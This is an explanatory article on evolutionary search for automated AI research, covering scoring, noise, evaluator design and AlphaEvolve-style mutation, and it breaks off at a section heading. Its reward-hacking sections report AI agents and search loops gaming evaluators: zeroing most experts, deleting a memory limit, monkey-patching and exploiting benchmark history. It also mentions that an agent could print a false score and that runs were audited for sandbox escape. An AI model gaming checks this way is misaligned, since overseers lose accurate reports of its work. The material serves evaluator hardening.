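# Open-ended evolutionary search for automated AI research

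## What open-ended evolutionary search is

Evolutionary search improves something by varying it, testing the variants, and making new variants from those that did well. Programmers have long applied this method to computer programs, which is called genetic programming. Since about 2022, language models have often produced the variants, and the programs have increasingly been ones that AI researchers would otherwise write themselves, such as training recipes, network designs, and the code that lets a language model act as an agent. A search is open-ended when its designers intend it to keep producing new and useful things with no fixed end point, rather than only to maximize one number.

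### The loop

Almost every system of this kind repeats the same five steps.

1. Start. A person supplies a starting program, which usually works but need not work well.
2. Vary. The system makes a new candidate (a program, a training recipe or an agent) out of earlier ones. A change to a single earlier candidate is a mutation. Recombination, which older papers call crossover, takes parts or ideas from two or more.
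3. Run. A computer executes the candidate. For a training recipe, that means training a model with it.
4. Score. The evaluator, the code that carries out the run, turns the outcome into a number, such as the trained model's error on examples it has never seen.
5. Select. A rule picks which candidates stay in the archive, the stored set from which the system draws the parents of the next round. The loop then goes back to step 2.

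In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) built a version of evolutionary search simple enough to follow by hand. Each candidate is a complete learning algorithm made of three functions, Setup, Predict and Learn. The evaluator clears the memory, runs Setup once, and then runs Predict and Learn on each training example in turn. Only Learn has access to the correct answer. The evaluator then runs Predict alone on a separate set of examples and averages the error. To choose a parent, the system randomly samples programs (usually ten) from a population of 100 to 1,000 and copies the best one. It usually makes a random change to the copy, then adds it to the population and deletes the oldest member, regardless of how well that member performed.

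No step in this requires any grasp of machine learning. By the same token, the loop can select only for what the evaluator measures.

### Optimizing a score, and going on forever

If the loop has a single score to raise, it is an optimizer, and it is finished when the score stops rising. Open-endedness is harder to define, because a system can produce new things forever without producing anything interesting. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes that a system is open-ended for a given observer if that observer finds its outputs both novel and learnable.

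The formal version runs as follows. The system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$, which could be programs, game strategies or aircraft designs. At time $t$ the observer has seen the artifacts up to that point and has a statistical model that predicts any later one. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error of the prediction made at time $t$ about artifact $X_T$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over chance. The system is novel if

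$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any future artifact, and a still less predictable one comes later. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Here the artifact stays fixed while the observer's history grows, and more history has to make the prediction better.

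A television showing random static fails the novelty condition. Once an observer has learned the distribution of the static, more watching can't make it any more predictable. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels does keep showing something new, but it fails the learnability condition because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Usefulness enters the definition through the choice of $\ell$, since neither inequality has a term for it. An observer who counts only errors in predicting how well a training recipe works will find only differences in performance interesting. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix $\ell$ beforehand, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could discard the system's artifacts and find open-endedness in artifacts it invented itself.

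Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long it is observed. AdA, a DeepMind agent that practised on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training and then began to level off, so under the definition it is open-ended only for about that long. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, also qualifies, because its successive strategies kept beating human players who had studied the earlier ones. AlphaGo's score, winning, was fixed, so having a score does not by itself make a search closed. In self-play the opponent improves along with the player, so winning keeps getting harder. A language model trained once on a fixed dataset does not qualify, since an observer able to model the dataset eventually has nothing left to learn from it.

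Hughes and colleagues argue the AlphaGo case in words, without computing either inequality. Taken literally, the learnability condition fails if even one artifact in the sequence is uninformative, and few real systems could meet it. The definition is still useful because anyone who calls a search open-ended has to specify an observer and a time period.

### Why aiming at the goal can fail

One practical reason to look beyond optimization is that rewarding progress toward a goal can steer a search away from it. The intermediate steps that lead to a good result, called stepping stones in this literature, often look nothing like the result. For example, feathers likely evolved for insulation and only later served for flight (Quanta Magazine, 2019), so selecting animals by how far they flew would have eliminated early feathers.

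Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using six distance sensors and four that acted as a compass towards the goal, and evolution altered the network. One version of the search scored a robot by how near the goal it finished: $f=b-d$, where $d$ is the final distance and $b$ a constant that keeps the score positive. The other version, novelty search, left the goal out and scored a robot by how far its finishing point lay from those of other robots:

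$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

The $\mu_i$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of robot $x$, drawn from the current population and from an archive of robots whose behaviour was unusual when they first appeared. A robot gets a low score if it ends up where many others have. A robot that scores above a threshold enters the archive. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

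| Maze | Novelty search | Scored by distance to goal | Parents chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, enclosed | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard, enclosed | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

Both searches always solved the medium maze, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, while the search based on distance to the goal needed 56,334. The hard maze has dead ends that run close to the goal, so a search had to go through robots that finished farther away before it could find one that reached the goal. On that maze, selecting parents by distance worked no better than selecting them at random. (A later passage of the paper reports four successes for the distance-based search instead of three, but the conclusion is the same.) In a separate test with a simulated two-legged robot, novelty search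 evolved controllers that walked significantly further than those evolved by rewarding walking.

Novelty search and the distance score both mostly failed in the open maze, and novelty search did hardly better. With two walls gone, a robot can finish somewhere new by wandering across the empty plane at a slightly different angle, which doesn't help the search solve the maze. The description of behaviour also mattered. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only each robot's distance from the goal instead of its finishing position, novelty search solved the enclosed hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Novelty search therefore still depended on human knowledge of the problem, but in the choice of what counts as different rather than in the score. This is a concern for a search over computer programs, because programs can differ trivially in endless ways, and program space looks much more like the open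 plane than the walled maze.

Lehman and Stanley also designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so the result shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it is. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* claims more broadly that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps guide the search.

### What language models changed

Those robots ran on neural networks, where a small change to a connection strength usually makes a small change in behaviour. In code, by contrast, changing a single character can stop a program from running, and the number of possible edits grows rapidly with the program's length. According to the survey *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023), most genetic programming therefore restricts edits to ready-made pieces, such as whole if/else blocks, which means deciding in advance what the search can build.

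AutoML-Zero, by contrast, aimed to restrict the search as little as possible. Real and colleagues allowed 65 operations, all typically learned by the end of high school, and deliberately excluded derivatives and every machine-learning concept. In the main experiments, the programs started empty. A mutation inserted or deleted one random instruction, rewrote a whole function at random, or swapped one argument of an instruction for another. Useful programs are extremely rare in such a space. Random sampling found about one acceptable program in ten million for fitting a linear relationship, even in a space reduced to make the search easier. For other trivial tasks, the figure can be one in $10^{12}$. Evolution was five times as efficient as random sampling on the linear task, and the gap widened as tasks got harder.

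The project was feasible because the search was fast. Real and colleagues used tiny proxy tasks and skipped programs equivalent to ones already tested, which let them search 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core. Their least restricted experiment used 10,000 processes. At those rates, a five-day run, their usual length, covers on the order of ten trillion programs.

Given data labelled by a small neural network, the search found a two-layer network and the code for backpropagation, the standard way of training one, though Real and colleagues had limited the operations to those such a network needs. In less restricted experiments on small images, the best evolved algorithm classified 84.06 percent of unseen test images correctly, compared with 82.22 percent for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.65 percent for logistic regression. The gain is real, but the hand-designed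 network was a weak baseline. The best image models of the time relied on convolution and batch normalization, which the program space could not express.

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) kept the evolutionary loop but replaced random mutations with edits written by a language model. The model had 300 million parameters, which was small even then. It was trained on diffs, which are the changes programmers save to shared code on GitHub, each with a short message stating its purpose. Given a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", the model writes a change like one a person might have made.

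To compare random mutation with edits by a language model, they took a short function that computes whether the sum of four bits is odd or even, planted up to five bugs in it, and counted how often a single edit fixed them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and 100,000 attempts at fixing all five produced no repair. The language model could still fix all five at once. Its success rate dropped noticeably only when the fifth bug was added, which was of a different type from the other four. The test slightly overstates the model's ability, because four of the bugs were misnamed variables and fixing an ordinary function is easier than inventing one.

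The main experiment required more invention, because the model had to write Python programs that describe walking robots made of point masses and springs, and it had seen no examples of these in training. Each run started from a few crude hand-written walkers and evaluated 1,024,000 candidates. The archive was a grid of 1,728 cells, divided by height, width and mass, and each cell held the best walker found so far with that build. Keeping the best of each kind is called quality-diversity search. Most runs filled nearly the whole grid. Training the model further on the edits whose walkers had entered the grid then made its later edits much more productive.

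The counts of a million and ten trillion candidates aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and one search started from working code and the other from nothing. Still, when most edits make sense, a search clearly needs fewer candidates, so it can use an evaluator that takes far longer than a fraction of a millisecond, as training a serious model does. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) formalizes this approach, which performs the familiar operators of genetic programming by prompting a model. Hughes and colleagues add that a language model can also help with selection, because its training data contains so much of what people find interesting.

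A drawback of using a model trained on human edits is that it brings human habits back into the search. Real and colleagues wanted to keep those habits out because they argued that human-designed parts bias the results towards human-designed algorithms. Lehman and colleagues saw something similar when the model's edits to walkers improved after they rewrote the interface to look more like everyday Python.

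### The case for automating AI research this way

The argument predates language models that write good code. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts two routes to general AI. In the manual route, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then have to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. In the other, they build an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns both the pieces and how to combine them. This algorithm would have to produce network architectures, learning algorithms and suitable learning environments. Clune considers the environments the hardest and least studied of the three.

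He gave two main reasons to take the second route seriously. The first was that learned solutions have repeatedly displaced hand-designed ones in the history of the field. In computer vision, people first programmed the whole system, then designed the features and let a machine learn to use them, and from about 2012 let it learn everything. The second was that the method has already worked once, when Darwinian evolution, which he called "remarkably unintelligent", produced the human mind. He thought the automated route was more likely to succeed first, though he said he was highly uncertain.

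Clune has since co-founded a company based on the idea, Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive), with Richard Socher as chief executive. Another founder is Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author of the definition of open-endedness given above. Recursive's home page describes biological and cultural evolution as two open-ended processes that each "grow an archive of interestingly different discoveries". It counts the science of AI as another, in which humans have so far made the discoveries. The company expects AI to take over that work, as learned methods replaced hand-designed ones, and expects the approach to extend from AI research to other sciences. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) describes the company as betting on AI systems that improve by analysing their own performance, without human intervention. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive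 emerges from stealth with $650 million*, Rocktäschel sees the work as urgent because of an "information barrier", the novelist Stanisław Lem's term for the point at which knowledge grows faster than people can absorb it.

The claim that a search can make discoveries in AI is made here alongside a second claim, that of recursive self-improvement. Der Spiegel (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a chain in which a model programs a more powerful copy of itself, which then programs the next. In a July 2026 announcement from Amazon, Recursive said that its system already outperforms years of human optimization and that the advantage "will compound" as its research loops run on their own. Clune's argument from history applies to the first claim, but compounding also requires each improvement to make the system better at finding further improvements. A better-trained image classifier,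 for example, does not do this.

The founders do not present the project as inherently safe. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes of tremendous risks. One reason he gives for going ahead is that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway.

An early doubt is whether evolution is a good precedent for this kind of search. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and Clune grants that it "required unfathomable amounts of computation". He calls how to abstract the part that mattered an open scientific question. A single success is also little evidence of the odds. And evolution had no fixed evaluator, since what it took to survive kept changing as other organisms changed. Lehman and colleagues make the same point about human invention, where doors created an opportunity for keys, and keys for lock picks. A loop that tunes a training recipe against one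 benchmark lacks these changing demands, so it copies only part of the process that the precedent supports.

The usual reply is that a language model starts from what people have already written, rather than from the first replicating molecule. That is a reasonable answer to the objection about time, but it does much less to solve the problem of the evaluator. Lehman and colleagues distinguish weak open-endedness, in which discovery continues for a while and then levels off, from strong open-endedness, which would still be producing more interesting things after a million years. In 2022 they knew of no algorithm that came close to the strong kind. Two years later, Hughes and colleagues expected both AdA and POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses along with the agents that cross them, to stop producing novelty once they had exhausted the possibilities of their simulated worlds. Systems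 that set their own tasks are one attempt to overcome this limit.

### What people still decide

"Without human intervention" can mean several things, because a system can take over just one of choosing the problem, the score, the search procedure, or which results to believe, while people still do the rest.

AutoML-Zero set out to minimize human participation, but people still chose the problem, the score and the search procedure. The problem was to tell apart pairs of classes in a standard collection of small images, and the score was an algorithm's typical accuracy over a set of such tasks. For the search procedure, people chose the permitted operations, the three kinds of mutation, the population size and the rule for picking parents. In novelty search, people removed the goal from the score but then had to decide what made two robots different. In *Evolution through Large Models*, the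 language model took over writing the edits, while people still wrote the messages that prompted them and chose height, width and mass as the dimensions of variety.

Real and colleagues had to do a surprising amount of work to decide which results to believe. They held back some tasks for choosing among the winners of separate runs and a further test set for the final comparison. They repeated that comparison with five random seeds and removed parts of the best program to see which ones mattered. They also had to read the code, because some problems did not show up in the score. For example, an evolved program might set its learning rate by multiplying two of its own variables, because the product happened to be a good value on the tasks used in the search, though it would not be on other tasks. They found such lines and replaced them by hand.

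## Setting a goal that can be scored and checking each gain

Real and colleagues could check AutoML-Zero's winners by hand after the search had ended. That is harder when a search runs unattended and builds each candidate on the last, because later candidates inherit any false gain accepted early. Before the run starts, researchers therefore have to fix the starting program, the part of it that candidates may change, the evaluator, the budget for each attempt, and the data and code that the search cannot access.

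### The autoresearch task

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a small public task that illustrates these choices. A coding agent tries to improve the training code for a small language model overnight. It edits the code, trains a model for five minutes on one GPU (the kind of chip on which most AI models train), and keeps the edit if the score improves. This original version is about the simplest search possible, because each edit builds on the last version kept and the agent doesn't draw on an archive. Other groups have since run more elaborate searches on the same task.

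The starting program, `train.py`, contains the model, the training loop and the optimizer, which turns the model's errors into changes to its weights. It is a cut-down version of nanochat, Karpathy's code for training a small language model, and it already contains many good choices. The agent may change anything in this file but nothing else. A second file, `prepare.py`, contains the time limit, the code that loads the data and the function that computes the score. The person running the search writes instructions in a third file, in plain English.

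*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gives a fuller set of rules for the task. The agent may not install new software or change the tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens that the model reads. A run fails if it crashes, runs out of memory, exceeds its time limit or prints no readable score, unless the cause is an obvious bug that the agent can fix quickly.

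At five minutes per attempt, the agent makes about 100 attempts in a night. Because the limit is on time rather than training steps, a larger model completes fewer steps, and the agent has to find out whether the larger size makes up for that. The drawback is that the best recipe depends on the chip. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a search on Nvidia's H100 chip. The company then had to transfer the result to another Nvidia chip, the B200, for a fair comparison with public results.

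The score is the number of bits per byte on validation text, which the model never trains on. *JANUS* (2026) gives the formula. Let $p(y_i)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct token $y_i$ after reading the tokens before it, let $\ell_i=-\ln p(y_i)$, and let $b_i$ be the number of bytes that the token takes up. Then

$$\mathrm{BPB}=\frac{\sum_i \ell_i}{\ln 2\,\sum_i b_i}.$$

Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts natural logarithms to bits. Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/16, and tokens average four bytes. Each token then takes 4 bits to encode, or 1 bit per byte. Plain storage uses 8 bits per byte, so this model could in principle compress the text to an eighth of its size. Lower scores are better. Scoring per byte keeps comparisons fair between models with different sets of tokens, since a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions.

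### What an evaluator needs

Autoresearch suits this kind of search unusually well. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), which evolved code for computer systems such as job schedulers and load balancers, found that the method works best when the change is confined to a small piece of code, it is easy to tell which of two candidates is better, and each test is quick and cheap. Speed matters because a search may need hundreds or thousands of tests. One problem in the paper, compressing a model's weights, could take more than 12 hours per round. At 12 hours each, a thousand rounds run in sequence would take 500 days.

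The paper advises that an evaluator should reproduce the behaviour that matters to the problem, though it need not reproduce the whole system, and that it should cover varied conditions. One test problem was to finish a computing job before a deadline using cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any moment. When the evaluator contained only one pattern of withdrawals, the search produced policies that did worse on other patterns. In the main experiment, the search therefore used a sample of 30 percent of the recorded patterns, and the final figure came from the full set. The full set includes that 30 percent, so the final test was not entirely on new data.

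Faster evaluation is generally less accurate, so *Barbarians at the Gate* suggests a cascade of tests. A rough, fast cost model discards most candidates, a slower simulator tests the rest, and only the best run on the real system. The cascade fails when the rough stage ranks candidates wrongly, because it discards good ones before a more accurate stage can test them.

When a search combines several goals into a single score, someone also has to decide how much weight each goal gets. Large "mixture-of-experts" models contain many sub-networks, called experts, which an operator has to spread over many GPUs so that no GPU gets too much work. The evaluator for this problem took an equally weighted average of how even the load was and how fast the balancing code ran. The researchers write that they struggled to decide on those weights, and different weights could have led to a different winner.

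Researchers also have to choose how to score broken candidates. KernelBench tests code for GPUs, and in the version that *JANUS* describes, a candidate that fails any correctness check scores zero. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a follow-up to *Barbarians at the Gate*, recommends giving invalid programs a reduced score, because a program with one fault may contain an idea worth inheriting. Partial credit helps the search, but the winning program still has to pass every check.

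### How much of a gain is luck

Two runs of the same training recipe end with slightly different scores, because the random seed sets the model's initial weights. A candidate can therefore score higher than its parent even if its recipe is no better.

How much the noise between runs matters depends on the set-up. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) ran a version of autoresearch on a small Apple computer and, over 26 runs, found a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte between runs of the same recipe. That is more than twice the total gain, from 0.9948 to 0.9777, that *AutoScientists* (2026) reports after seven accepted improvements on the task. The Apple machine completed only 20 training steps in its five minutes, so the starting weights probably still had a large effect on the score. Recursive, which used data-centre GPUs, lists low variance as an advantage of the task. Anyone who moves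 the task to new hardware therefore has to measure the noise again.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* shows how to design a check that accounts for noise. The company had 18 AI models work on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality. This contest counts the training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28, whereas Autoresearch scores the loss reached in a fixed time. The loss is the average of the $\ell_i$ above, so 3.28 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of roughly 1 in 27.

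To claim a record, an agent runs a script that trains its recipe eight times, on seeds that the agent cannot change. A frozen program accepts the claim only if the mean of the eight losses is below 3.27859. Prime Intellect estimates the chance of passing by luck alone at roughly one in a thousand.

Those figures imply a value for the noise. Take a recipe whose true average is exactly 3.28, and write $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of its loss from seed to seed. The mean of eight runs then has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{8}$. In a normal distribution, one result in a thousand lies more than 3.09 standard deviations below the average, so

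$$3.28-3.27859=3.09\times\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{8}},\qquad \sigma\approx 0.0013.$$

Now suppose a search tries 100 candidates, each exactly as good as its parent, and runs each once. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations from the mean, so the luckiest candidate would on average look $2.51\times 0.0013\approx 0.0033$ better than its parent's true average. This is more than twice the acceptance rule's margin of 0.0014, and about 14 of the 100 candidates would clear that margin by chance.

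Running every candidate eight times would shrink the luckiest one's apparent gain to just over 0.0011, which is within the margin. But the one-in-a-thousand figure applies to each claim separately. If an agent submitted 100 worthless recipes for the full test, the chance of at least one passing would be nearly one in ten, assuming their results are independent.

The rule can also reject real improvements. A recipe with a true average of 3.279 beats the target but would pass less than one time in five. Because the rule is stricter, the baseline recipe passes Prime Intellect's check at 3,290 steps, whereas the public leaderboard accepted it at 3,250.

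A single run can also make a good idea look bad. A change with a real gain of 0.001 would score worse than its parent's true average more than one time in five. According to Prime Intellect, weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one seed, while stronger ones tested borderline changes on three seeds and used eight only when the odds justified the extra runs.

Comparing two recipes takes less compute if both run on the same seed, because part of the random variation is then common to both and cancels out. Prime Intellect deliberately left this method out of its instructions. In 42 of about 100 runs, however, the agents found that repeating a recipe on one seed still changed the loss, because GPUs do not compute in exactly the same way each time. They also found that this noise was much smaller than the noise between seeds, and several then rebuilt their testing around shared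 seeds.

Real searches contain some candidates that are better, which softens the calculation above. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out by how much. If the true effects of the candidates vary with standard deviation $s$, and the measurements add independent noise with standard deviation $e$, then on average the winner's true lead over the average candidate is only a fraction

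$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

of its measured lead. If candidates differ from each other as much as the noise does, half of the winner's lead is real. Late in a search, when the big gains are gone and most edits do little, $s$ shrinks and the fraction falls towards zero.

Hu and Tang tested this on language models that rewrote their own instructions for answering questions. The noise came from the choice of test questions, which extra training seeds don't reduce. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 percent of proposals improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. When the loop reused the same 16 questions to judge every proposal, its final score overstated accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, it overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

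Surprisingly, none of the stricter rules tried for accepting a change led to better final results than keeping whatever scored higher. Careful acceptance may therefore help the search less than one would expect. But scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions that the search had never used removed the average bias in the reported gain, though any single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

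### Raising the score the wrong way

Repeated runs help only if the score measures the right thing. Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a search keeps whatever scores well. If a loophole is easier to find than an improvement, the search will tend to find the loophole first and pass it on to later candidates.

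*Let the Barbarians In* gives several examples from its own searches. One candidate for balancing experts across GPUs got an excellent balance by assigning zero weight to 97 percent of the experts. On another problem, the language model deleted the variable that set the memory limit, caught the resulting error, and carried on without a limit. A candidate for sending data cheaply between cloud regions cut the cost by 90 percent by not sending some of the data.

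Kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, are an obvious place for such tricks. KernelBench scores a kernel by how many times faster it runs than a reference version, provided it passes the correctness checks, so a kernel that skips half the work and still passes can look twice as fast. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) lists loopholes in KernelBench's checks among the documented cases. It also lists monkey-patching (replacing parts of a program while it runs) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On SWE-bench, where the task is to repair real software, agents exploited the project's stored history of changes.

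Reward hacking also occurs on training benchmarks. In Prime Intellect's earlier speedruns, some models abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test, so the number is now fixed at eight. Recursive had to remove what it calls minor reward hacks from an online community's best autoresearch solution before using it as a comparison.

### What the defences miss

The most basic defence is to freeze the evaluator and limit what a candidate may change. *Let the Barbarians In* found that hacks were more frequent and more subtle when the language model could rewrite a whole file than when it could edit only marked passages. The memory limit, for instance, could have been placed outside the marked passage, where the model couldn't edit it.

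Freezing the scoring file does not protect a score that passes through code the agent controls. In autoresearch, the scoring function is in the frozen file, but the official score is the number that `train.py` prints. The agent may edit `train.py`, so it could make the script print a false number. A separate program that loads the finished model and scores it would prevent this. Freezing an evaluator also preserves its mistakes, so a check that does not require any work from 97 percent of the experts will have the same flaw on every run.

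Hidden tests stop a search from tuning candidates to particular answers, but they don't catch a trick that also works on the hidden cases. Fresh workloads would not have exposed the unused experts if the evaluator had kept measuring only balance and speed. Hidden tests also become less reliable with use, because each decision to keep a candidate passes a little information about the test data into the search. In autoresearch, for example, the validation text is not used for training but still influences which recipe is chosen. The risk is smaller there than in Hu and Tang's loops, since *AutoScientists* used about 21 million tokens of test text on the autoresearch task, while those loops used 16 to 256 questions.

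Rerunning a candidate on new seeds shows whether its score was due to luck, but a loophole usually works on every seed. So Recursive removed the hacks from the community solution before averaging its score over ten seeds. Averaging alone would have reduced the noise in the score without removing the hacks' contribution.

Someone has to read the code and logs to find loopholes that no test anticipates. Prime Intellect had a language model audit every run hourly. After hundreds of reports showed no cheating or escape from the sandbox, the company stopped the audits and instead checked results when it reviewed progress or exported the records. The clean reports are encouraging, but they don't prove that the agents never cheated, because the auditor could have missed something. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes from recent work on such checkers that an agent can attack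 any single learned checker.

Audits also find accidental faults. O'Reilly published an account of an autoresearch run of 40 experiments in which a linter, a tool that tidies code automatically, kept changing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 after the agent saved the file and before the run began. The scores were real, but they belonged to different recipes from the ones the agent had written. The author noticed only when going through the logs after progress had stalled.

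### Whether a fixed score can stand for progress

All these defences rely on the score itself being sound. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, object to this and let the scoring change during the search. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure can lose its value once people make it a target. They also argue that research goals are often vague at the start and change as understanding grows, and that accuracy, cost, novelty and explanatory power may have no stable order of importance.

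In their system, a language model writes many scoring functions, and each function ranks all the candidates. The system combines the rankings, giving more weight to newer functions and to those that agree with the others. They tested it on programs that solve a standard logic puzzle, which is to find true-or-false values for many variables that satisfy a long list of conditions. For these programs, speed on small puzzles is a poor guide to speed on large ones.

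An expert wrote one fixed score that estimated the effort needed to solve a large puzzle by fitting curves to results on smaller ones. It ranked the program design 247 second among 414, although nobody had tested that program on puzzles with more than 320 variables. Design 340, which had solved puzzles with 1,810 variables, came sixth. The combined ranking put design 247 in 172nd place.

The evidence for changing the score during the search is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues ran the search on the expert's fixed score alone, one run produced the fastest program that they measured at 2,560 variables, with a median of 497,000 steps against 655,000 for design 340. A second run with the same settings never got past 640 variables. With so few runs, the difference between fixed and changing scores is hard to separate from luck. Zhang and colleagues also compared the two methods on a fixed measure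 that they chose themselves, the largest puzzle that a program could solve more than half the time. They acknowledge that a majority of scoring functions with the same blind spot would reinforce each other, so agreement between scores doesn't guarantee that a gain is real.

Recursive takes a more conventional approach to bad scores, choosing benchmarks whose evaluators people can harden against hacks. The search helps because each hack it finds points to a missing check. After the case of the unused experts, the researchers added a rule that every expert must receive at least one copy. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates this process, using one program to attack an evaluator and another to repair it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* tests repaired evaluators against stronger agents than those used in the repair,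 which matters because an evaluator that withstands one generation of models may fail against the next.

Repairing a score works well against loopholes but only partly answers Zhang and colleagues. Repairs can bring the score closer to what its designers intended, but the designers may have chosen the wrong goal. Even a flawless autoresearch score would measure only how well a small model does after five minutes of training. Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from its speedrun would carry over to real model training.

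Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that a swarm of agents can work on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate or has a more efficient proxy. No such metric exists for whether a result explains anything or whether other researchers will build on it. A language model can judge these instead, but *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that agreement with the truth falls sharply once scoring is no longer mechanical.

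## Producing new candidates by changing and combining old ones

The quality of new candidates depends heavily on which earlier programs and instructions go into the language model's prompt.

### One round of AlphaEvolve

Many later systems follow the design of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the agent's loop with a program that trains an image classifier. The user supplies a complete program, puts comments around the blocks that the system may change, and writes the function that returns the scores. In the commercial version, the customer still has to build the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*.

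In each round, the system draws from the archive one parent program for the model to change and some other programs, called inspirations, for it to read alongside the parent. In the illustration, the prompt first shows an earlier program, a plain stack of convolution layers with an accuracy of 0.796. It then shows the parent, which uses three residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) and has an accuracy of 0.862, followed by a request for a new idea that draws on expert knowledge of optimization and machine learning. The model must write each change as a pair of passages, an exact copy of the old code and the new code that should replace it.

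The model answers with a short rationale and two changes. It replaces the three residual blocks with six and the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at each step. A simple program then finds the passages the model quoted from the parent, swaps in the new ones, and leaves everything else unchanged.

AlphaEvolve's evaluator then runs the child program, optionally through a cascade of tests set up by the user. One evaluation can take on the order of 100 compute-hours if it runs in parallel. The user may also have a separate model grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity. AlphaEvolve stores the child in the archive with its scores and output. It does not retrain the model, so feedback comes mainly from including the program and its results in later prompts.

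Users can add equations or whole papers to the prompt. They can also let the model write some of its own instructions, which the system evolves in a separate archive. Novikov and colleagues used two models, a fast one to produce many suggestions and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.

AlphaEvolve has no separate crossover step in this loop. The model can borrow from the inspirations, but the prompt doesn't require it to, so the same procedure can produce either a mutation or a recombination.

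### Ways to make a candidate

ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, uses one kind of prompt for small edits in AlphaEvolve's format, another for full rewrites, and a third for combining the parent with a second program from the archive (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, *ShinkaEvolve*, 2025).

A small edit keeps most of a working program intact and makes it easier to tell what caused a change in the score. It also requires less output, since the model doesn't have to rewrite the whole file. But a small edit cannot easily reorganize a program. If a better design needs a different data layout in five places, all five places have to change at once.

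AlphaEvolve can request a full rewrite when the code is very short or when a small modification would not be enough. The model may then also change parts that worked or that it should not touch, so ShinkaEvolve checks after every rewrite that the protected passages are unchanged.

For crossover, the wording of the prompt matters because two programs rarely fit together line by line. *RideSkill* (2026), which evolves programs for assigning passengers to shared cars, shows the model both parents with their scores on different families of test cases. It asks the model to identify the mechanism that makes each parent strong on its best families, then build a child from both. This can save a good trick that would otherwise disappear from the population because its program does well on one family but badly overall. *AutoICE* (2025), which generates C code, has the model improve one parent with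 logic from the other, so the child starts from one coherent program. *CoEvo* (Guo, Zhang and Lin, 2024), which searches for formulas that fit scientific data, uses one crossover prompt for children that resemble their parents and another for children that differ sharply from them.

Merging research branches is crossover on a larger scale. A branch is a line of descent that has accumulated several changes, and merging two branches is meant to keep the gains of both. This is attractive because each branch has already passed several rounds of testing. However, each branch's settings may be tuned to its own earlier changes, so the merged program may need retuning before it performs well. ShinkaEvolve develops separate populations, called islands, and draws both parents of a crossover from the same island. Two lines that began on different islands can therefore combine only after a program has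 migrated between islands.

The archive may also lack an idea that the search needs. Scientific literature can supply it, even if it was published after the model's training ended. Users of AlphaEvolve can provide papers by hand, while *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) adds automated literature research to the method. But literature can also narrow the search. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that better retrieval often makes a model's outputs less varied, because the model relies too heavily on the passages it has just read.

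### When two changes only work together

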